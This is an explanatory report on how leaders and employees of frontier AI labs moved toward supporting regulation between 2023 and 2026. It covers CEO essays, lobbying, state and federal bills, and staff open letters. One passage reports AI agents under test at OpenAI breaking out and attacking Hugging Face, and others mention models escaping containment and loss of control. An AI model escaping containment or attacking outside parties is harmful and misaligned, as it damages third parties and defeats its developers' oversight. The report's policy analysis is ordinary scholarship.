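# What moves AI lab leaders and workers toward supporting AI regulation

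## What does it mean for an AI lab's leaders or staff to support regulation?

AI regulation is the law that governs how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence. Since 2023, some of the most insistent calls for it have come from people inside the industry, who would have to obey it. They work for frontier AI companies, or labs, the few firms that train the most capable models. These are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

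The best known of these people are the chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was its chief executive until the second half of 2026 and is now its chair. Below them are research leaders such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The group also includes ordinary staff and former staff, who can sometimes speak more freely than their old colleagues.

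In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 current employees of every rank asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development deliberately, if that proves necessary. Their other ways of supporting regulation depend a good deal on rank. A chief executive can hold back a product or send lobbyists to Washington, while an engineer can give money, argue internally or resign. Calling both of them supporters of regulation doesn't specify which regulation they want or what they are prepared to do for it.

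### Kinds of rule

A binding rule is a legal requirement that an authority can enforce, while a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company chooses to keep it. On 29 September 2026, the labs signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. The Axios column *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) classes the accord as voluntary. Binding rules for frontier AI come in five main kinds.

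Transparency laws require a company to publish how it assesses the dangers of its models and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since 1 January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report an incident to the state.

Outside testing is done by people who do not work for the model's maker. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator see the company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreements.

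Licensing, or a power to block, lets an authority keep a model off the market or withdraw it. The usual comparison is with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

Liability makes a company answer in court for harm after it happens. Anthropic's framework would preserve existing state-law claims, and a company could not escape them merely by showing that it had complied with federal rules.

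Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, across all companies at once. The worry is that automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI, could make progress too fast for anyone to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

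These rules place very different burdens on a company. Publishing a safety report takes staff time, whereas a blocked release can stop a product launch. Rules also differ in whom they cover and what they replace. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would also have Congress pre-empt (override) state laws on the same subject only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Without such a condition, a company could sincerely call for federal regulation and end up subject to fewer rules than before.

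### Six steps of support

Support for any of these rules can be divided into six steps, roughly in order of how much a person or company gives up by taking them.

1. Saying that the technology is dangerous. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
2. Asking for rules in general. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, told Axios around the start of December 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation."
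3. Publishing a design. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body on the model of FINRA, the private watchdog that polices Wall Street brokers under federal oversight, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported.
4. Backing a particular bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while the California legislature was still considering it.
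5. Lobbying or paying for it. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million in two instalments to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.
6. Accepting a limit on one's own product that others can enforce. The nearest case is OpenAI's agreement in June 2026 to confine its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners that the US government had approved.

The second step is easy because a general call for rules contains no details for anyone to object to, whereas a specific design does. By mid-July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a design, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* found that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. They disagreed about who should make the final decision. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the first day, whereas Hassabis's body would begin with voluntary reviews.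 According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), Hassabis's body could also coordinate a slowdown if a review found major risks.

Backing a bill can be less of a burden for a lab than it seems. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that the law would formalise what it and several competitors already did. Its support is therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to accept burdens than support for an unfamiliar duty would be. It is still some evidence, because once a practice is legally required, a company can no longer drop it when a competitor does, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for wanting the bill.

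Lab leaders can also fund the push for lighter regulation. CIO Insider's *Anthropic puts $20 million into a super PAC operation* (2026) lists Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that favours lighter regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compared the $125 million that the committee planned to spend that year with Anthropic's first $20 million gift, made in February 2026. (Despite that headline, Anthropic says its gifts pay for public education and policy work and cannot go towards electing anyone.) An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have donated to Public First Action, which is on the other side of the debate. It adds that the two groups are closer on policy than the labels "pro" and "anti" suggest,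 since both accept some guardrails.

OpenAI's case comes closest to the sixth step but doesn't fully meet it, because the government made a request rather than giving an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the request as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A White House official later insisted that OpenAI had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Anthropic did receive an order that June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using its Mythos and Fable models, which in effect took them off the market. But obeying an order that a company cannot refuse shows very little about what the company supports.

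SB 53 fits the sixth step in a different way. It is enforceable, with monetary penalties, and Anthropic asked for it before having to comply. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents the company's plan for complying. However, SB 53 compels disclosure and doesn't keep any model off the market. Congress has not passed a law that would let an agency review a frontier model and refuse to approve it, so nobody can yet observe whether American executives who promise to accept that kind of limit would do so.

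### Belief, position and action

Outsiders can see all six steps, but they can't see a person's private views, which may not match them. Here, "belief" means what a person thinks privately, "position" means what they say in public, and "action" means what they lobby for, pay for or accept.

Amodei is the clearest case of someone who worried about AI's risks before he supported strict regulation. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, so his concern was recorded at the time. Yet for the next two years, he and his company asked for little more than transparency. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it even praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier California proposal. Nine months later, in June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models.

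Amodei says the danger was clear to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 but its exact form was not, so rules written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He adds that transparency "felt like all that was possible" politically. If that account is right, belief has at least two parts, whether AI is dangerous and whether a law passed now would make it less so. Amodei changed his mind about the second. It would then be a mistake to read his signature in 2023 as support for licensing, or his restraint in 2024 as a lack of worry. Because this is his own account, written afterwards, it may be tidier than events were, though the dates support its outline.

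A lab can also change what it does without changing its position. OpenAI went along with the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 but said that this sort of government access process should not become "the long-term default," as the German broadcaster DW reported. Brockman's record is harder to interpret. In November 2026, he and Altman published a memo in favour of shared limits on how capable AI may become, nine months after reports that his money had gone to a committee that wants lighter rules. He may have changed his mind in between, or he may see no conflict, since a person can want strict limits on superintelligence and few rules on everything else.

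Among ordinary staff, the usual gap is between what they believe and what they say publicly. A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list saved on launch day (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed the statement preferred not to attach their names.

### Testing a cause without an experiment

People attribute growing support for regulation to new capabilities, security incidents, public concern, government pressure, competition, and the warnings of colleagues who leave. We can't rerun the past few years without one of these factors to test its effect, but we can still use three questions to tell better explanations from worse ones.

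One check on any explanation for a change of position is whether the supposed cause came first. In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken out and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Amodei cited that incident as one of two things that convinced him the industry must slow down. The other was the speed-up from AI's growing role in building AI. The incident may well explain his call to slow down, but it cannot explain his call for mandatory testing, which he had already published in June.

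Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can confirm one, because several plausible causes often occur together. The three chief executives published their designs within about five weeks in the summer of 2026. In those same weeks, the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay frontier models, and the models' skill at finding security flaws was alarming officials and companies. The dates alone don't show whether the executives were responding to the technology or to the government.

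People's own accounts of why they support regulation are also evidence. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed the staff letter because he agreed with it, and he vouches for the sincerity of the other signatories he knows. He is answering critics who suspect hype or regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves. His testimony deserves weight because an engineer gains little from capture and knows his colleagues better than the critics do. But it covers only the people he knows, and even sincere supporters can have self-interested motives. An executive can honestly fear a technology and also notice that the rules would burden smaller rivals more, but would probably mention only the fear in an essay. Stated reasons are therefore most informative when they embarrass the speaker or the speaker's employer.

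The last question is whether people less exposed to the cause changed less. OpenAI's employees were closest to the Hugging Face incident, but they signed the staff letter at a lower rate than Anthropic's, whereas one might expect their rate to be the highest if the incident had driven the letter. As of 28 July, about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed (546 of 5,567), compared with one in thirty at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and slightly fewer than one in fifty at Google DeepMind (199 of 10,219). Andrew Trask calculated these rates using each company's headcount on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reprinted his figures.

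This is evidence against the incident being the only cause, but the incident may still have contributed. Anthropic attracts people who were already worried. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. Its chief executive had also signed, which makes signing safer for everyone below him. Trask's figures show how many people supported the letter on one evening, but the test requires knowing how much each group's support had changed. A better study would follow the same employees before and after the incident, or compare teams that work with unreleased models with teams that do not.

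Even then, the less exposed group would be hard to find, because news of the incident reached every lab at once and Amodei urged each company to act as though it had happened to them. If his competitors' staff saw it that way, a small difference between companies could mean either that the incident moved nobody or that it moved everyone about equally.

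## What have the companies and their chief executives asked for, and what have they lobbied for?

Checking any proposed cause against the dates requires knowing who asked for which rule, when, and what their company was lobbying or paying for at the time. Several companies asked for strict rules in 2023, backed away from them over the next two years, and returned to them in 2026.

### 2023: licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

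On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

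Six days later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, for the most powerful AI projects. The new agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. They also asked governments to leave models below a high threshold free of licences and audits, and they said the systems of the day fell below it.

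Meanwhile, the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which might have covered ChatGPT as it then existed. In London on 24 May, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. TIME then obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the Act's "high risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties. The text the European Parliament approved that June did not treat such systems as inherently high risk.

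OpenAI's requests in Washington and Brussels were compatible, because the company wanted strict control of systems that nobody had built yet and light regulation of the product it was selling. Strict control of future systems would have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023, so Altman's testimony is better evidence of what he feared than of how much regulation he would accept.

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee that July. He compared the AI models of the near future to cars and aircraft, and said new models should have to pass safety tests, some run by outsiders, before the public could use them. He added that the science of testing was in its infancy. Amodei still links to this testimony as an example of Anthropic's advocacy for regulation. It complicates his later account that transparency was the right thing to ask for in those years, because he had already asked for mandatory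 testing. Anthropic asked for less in the years that followed, and his 2026 proposal for mandatory testing was partly a return to his earlier position.

Microsoft's proposals went about as far as OpenAI's. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, published a blueprint that called for licensing highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Meta, by contrast, released Llama 2's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) in July for others to download and modify. Licensing is hard to reconcile with that approach, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive.

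Musk signed an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in July he announced a new AI company, xAI. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the labs use, sent its chief scientist, William Dally, to the Senate in September. He accepted that some risky uses of AI might need licences but dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction.

The day after Dally's testimony, Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting with Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and others. He asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand, though they later disagreed sharply about the first serious bill.

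### 2024: a bill with a number

California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill was milder in one respect than what Altman had requested a year earlier, because it did not require a licence.

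OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government rather than the states should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were, and that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Google and Meta also sent lawmakers their objections. Meta was concerned that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what others did with them.

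Anthropic first said it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted to remove a planned new agency and most of the state's power to enforce the law before any harm had happened. After Wiener accepted many of its requests, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs," but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. The letter was tepid and came only after Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill, though it still offered more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta did.

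Musk gave the clearest support of any chief executive, posting on 26 August that the decision was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. He has shown less support since then, but in 2024 he was further along the six steps than Altman.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. A month later Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act within 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic also increased their federal lobbying in 2024. MIT Technology Review, using federal disclosures, reported that OpenAI spent $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $24 million. We can't tell from these totals whether a company lobbied for or against regulation, but the labs closest to the safety debate still lobbied on a small scale by Washington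 standards.

### 2025: the retreat

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each sent the Trump administration suggestions for its AI plan, and both asked it to pre-empt state laws on frontier AI. OpenAI proposed relief from state rules for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government, which would have replaced binding rules with voluntary commitments.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May to testify before the Commerce Committee. He said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Two years earlier, he had proposed a licensing agency that would have done almost exactly what he now opposed. His company's models had become much more capable since then, so he is unlikely to have changed his position because he thought AI was less dangerous. The politics had also changed, as the new administration opposed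 regulation and Congress was preoccupied with China.

Later that month the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei argued against it in The New York Times on 5 June and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's later summary of his objection, which was to pre-empting state laws without a federal law to replace them. He did not object to pre-emption itself, a distinction that became important again in October 2026.

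In July, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft agreed to sign it, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest.

California's SB 53 divided the companies less than SB 1047 had, because it mainly required disclosure. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August asking the state to treat a company as compliant if it already followed federal or European arrangements, but did not ask him to veto the bill. After Newsom signed it, both OpenAI and Meta spoke favorably of the law.

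Money was also going to the opposing side. Leading the Future, the committee that favours lighter regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main committee supporting President Trump. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that it was preparing to spend $65 million through them.

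Nvidia sells chips rather than frontier models, so its interests differ from the labs'. Testing and licensing rules would mostly apply to its customers, while limits on exports to China would restrict its own sales. In 2025 the company fought a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. Huang told reporters in December that state-by-state AI regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that a federal rule would be wiser.

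Anthropic was the exception to the general retreat, but it was not yet asking for much. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted an essay in which Amodei still described transparency legislation as "the right place to start."

### Summer 2026: three designs

The companies' first joint request of the summer was for regulation of another industry. In June, Amodei, Altman and Suleyman signed an open letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders, because AI could help people turn such material into weapons. The signatories also wanted sellers to record what they sold and to whom, to help investigators after an attack. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that two think tanks organised the letter and that some DNA manufacturers also signed it.

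In February, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to do much of this, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. An organiser of the letter called the idea "noncontroversial," and for the AI companies it was, because others would do the screening. The letter is good evidence that the three men take the biological risk seriously, but it provides little evidence about whether they are willing to be regulated.

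Their proposals for their own industry were more demanding. Amodei wanted outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or government-authorised private bodies could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers, and with protections against political favouritism. He also said stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

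Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared Amodei's plan with those from Hassabis and Altman. Amodei modeled his on the Federal Aviation Administration, Hassabis on the brokers' watchdog FINRA, and Altman, again, on the IAEA.

| | Amodei (FAA) | Hassabis (FINRA) | Altman (IAEA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | A federal agency, informed by outside testers | A standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees | An international forum led by the United States |
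| What is mandatory? | Testing, security standards and incident reports from the start | Nothing at first; reviews could later become a condition of selling a model | Certification for countries and companies that want access |
| Who can block a release? | The government, immediately | Nobody at first; later, the body's rules could keep a model off the market | Members, by withholding frontier models and markets from those who don't comply |

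The choice of institution matters more than the agreement on testing. Altman's forum, for example, would depend on pressure between countries and would need many governments to join before it could do much. As Axios described it, the plan was also international, and it did not revive the domestic licensing agency that Altman had asked for in 2023 and rejected in 2025.

Hassabis's plan was the most popular with his rivals. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent." It would also have required less of them at first than the other plans. Zuckerberg was reportedly working on a memo of his own at the time.

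### September and October: an essay and a leaked bill

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published by Amodei on 12 September, went beyond testing finished models and addressed the speed of development. Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they could observe training as well as examine the finished model. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's.

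He also wrote that he had not asked for this earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong, so extra time would have been wasted. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that even a year or two more could greatly reduce the danger. This argument explains his change of position without implying that he was careless before.

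Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported its direction, according to VandeHei and Allen. Quick agreement with an essay commits a company to little, however, and the positions companies take in Congress are better evidence of commitment. Two days later, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive company in bipartisan talks on a bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since Altman had argued against pre-approval before the same committee sixteen months earlier.

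On 16 October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating to a few congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft weaker in several places than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July.

The most important was the power to block a model. Amodei's June essay had said the government should block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer and its users. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable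 and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The requirements for outside evaluators were weaker too. Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any federal standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could not later set such standards or define what counts as a safe model, so any tightening of the rules would need another act of Congress.

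Anthropic's draft would also have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the three laws that Amodei had listed in June as ones Anthropic supported and helped to pass. FRONTIER would have overridden them too, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it already was.

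Hashim does credit the draft with some improvements on FRONTIER, including better rules on company security and provisions for automated AI research and models that escape containment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's June framework as a bill, and that the draft left out much of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. He conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

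That answers the charge that the draft was everything Anthropic wanted, but it doesn't explain why the provisions in the draft favoured the developer. Mowshowitz points out that a company which circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would settle for. The company's recent history may better explain those provisions. The Commerce Department had forced two of its models off the market in June, and Amodei's essay that month had already asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. After that, Anthropic might well want a judge to check the government's power over its next model. The motive is understandable, but the draft still gave the government a much weaker power to block models than Amodei had described in public. The episode is the best available evidence that the legislation a lab drafts can differ from what its essays call for.

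### 30 November: Amodei's second essay and the OpenAI memo

By the end of November, Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders wanted a bill on AI. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen report his most concrete suggestions, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one and let the government block training as well as release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote.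 He still called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable."

His position on the states also differed from the one in the October draft. He now argued that any federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," with states free to go further in most areas. This went well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which had accepted pre-emption in exchange for a strong enough federal law. On liability, passages that Mowshowitz quotes show that he kept to the framework's position. The October criticism and the November election both came before he changed his position on the states, so the dates can't show which influenced him more.

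Anthropic paired the essay with a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

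If that description of the race is right, the delay was a real sacrifice, and Anthropic made it around the time of its stock market debut, when new shareholders were watching. But Anthropic chose the length, and nobody outside the company could have enforced it. The same is true of its other new commitment, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The gap shows roughly how much of the policy Anthropic was willing to try alone, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because a company that fears falling behind has an obvious reason to do less alone than it would accept for everyone.

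In OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people," and said that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. This worry is more radical than Amodei's because it would remain even if AI passed every safety test. Yet they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

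An evolving limit can always be raised, and its effect depends on who sets it and how they measure it. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes the limits as something for the labs to agree on, which would make them voluntary unless a government enforced them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) notes that the memo refers to perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. He calls the memo a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits." That criticism is fair to the first principle until someone specifies a number for the limit, but it is too harsh on the second, because a duty to prove safeguards before each advance could be very strict.

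Other companies offered less detail. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments on the right balance. Suleyman said that week that regulation was unavoidable but did not propose a design for it, although Microsoft had published one three and a half years earlier.

### Where the companies stand on the bills of December 2026

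Within days Congress had three serious bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them as sharing a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. In July, by contrast, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act were promoting it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

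The three bills differ most in how strict they are. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

Amodei's five principles closely fit this common structure, and his view of state laws has fit it since 30 November. OpenAI's position is less clear. In its memo, the company demands proof of safeguards before each step, which resembles MONITOR's approval system. But Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice permanent, which OpenAI said in June it did not want. The company will probably have to choose between those two positions once the bill gets a hearing. Hassabis's standards body would be less strict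 than a Commerce Department regulator, at least at first. These similarities do not show that Amodei, OpenAI or Hassabis would back a particular bill.

All three chief executives wanted outside testing in the summer, but The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that their companies disagree over a Massachusetts proposal. The bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Hassabis writes the essays about AI, but Google, which owns his lab and is part of this dispute, does much of the lobbying.

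Anthropic and Nvidia also disagree over another set of bills. Mowshowitz lists three that Amodei wants Congress to pass to hold back China's AI development: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Nvidia has long argued against tighter limits on chip sales. Members of Congress criticised Huang at a series of hearings in the first week of December, so the dispute will probably become more public.

The side that wants lighter rules has more campaign money. Leading the Future's planned $125 million and Meta's reported $65 million total $190 million, nearly five times the $40 million that Anthropic has given to Public First Action. The comparison is rough because it mixes plans with gifts and counts only one donor on the side of stronger rules. Meta's committees also work on state races, where AI is one issue among several. Still, someone who read only the chief executives' 2026 essays would not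 expect the industry's political money to favor lighter rules.

The table places each company on the six steps. The number is the highest step that the company or its leader had publicly reached on rules for frontier AI in that year, and the text beside it includes actions that suggest less support. The DNA-screening bill does not count, because it regulates other companies. Some placements are debatable. Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024, which would put xAI at step 4, is not shown because it falls between the years in the columns.

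| Company | 2023 | 2025 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 3: proposed licensing and an IAEA for AI, after lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act | 2: wanted light federal rules; opposed pre-approval and sought relief from state laws | 3: proposed capability limits; supported Senate talks; Brockman had funded the campaign for lighter rules |
| Anthropic | 3: proposed mandatory testing before release | 4: endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ban on state AI laws | 5: gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards, but circulated a weak draft bill |
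| Google DeepMind | 2: supported regulation in general | 2: Google sought pre-emption of state laws | 3: Hassabis proposed a standards body; Google split from Anthropic over the Massachusetts bill |
| Microsoft | 3: proposed licences for models and data centres | 2: supported light federal rules, while its lobbyists backed the ban on state laws | 2: Suleyman called regulation unavoidable |
| Meta | 2: Zuckerberg accepted a role for government | 2: welcomed SB 53 once it was law, but refused the EU code and funded election committees | 2: Zuckerberg was reportedly preparing a memo in July |
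| xAI | 2: Musk called for a pause and for government oversight | 2: signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | 2: Musk supported the direction of Amodei's September essay |
| Nvidia | 2: accepted licences for some risky uses | 2: preferred one federal rule to state laws, and fought chip export limits | 2 at most: still at odds with supporters of chip export limits |

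## How many lab employees want regulation, and how does private worry become public?

A lab's lobbying reveals little about what its employees want. The best evidence of their views comes from two open letters published less than two years apart.

On 9 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill. They believed that the most powerful models might soon help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) adds that the bill would have protected employees who spoke up about risks. Three months earlier, some of the signatories had asked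 for a right to warn the public.

OpenAI, Google and Meta had all objected to the bill, so some of these people were contradicting their own employers. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* repeats a count by the San Francisco Standard, which found 37 of them: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others had mostly left those companies or worked somewhere friendlier to the bill. (Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, signed, and Musk had already backed the bill.)

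Thirty-seven signatures is a very small number, but they are strong evidence because each signer endorsed a particular bill, with penalties, that their employer openly opposed and was lobbying against. That puts these employees on the fourth of the six steps. The count is also a minimum, since others who liked the bill may not have wanted to disagree publicly with their managers.

### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

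*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of 28 July 2026, eventually attracted more than ten times as many signatures as the 2024 letter, all from current employees. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. People may need to buy time, it argues, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world doesn't have the tools to slow everyone down together. The letter therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

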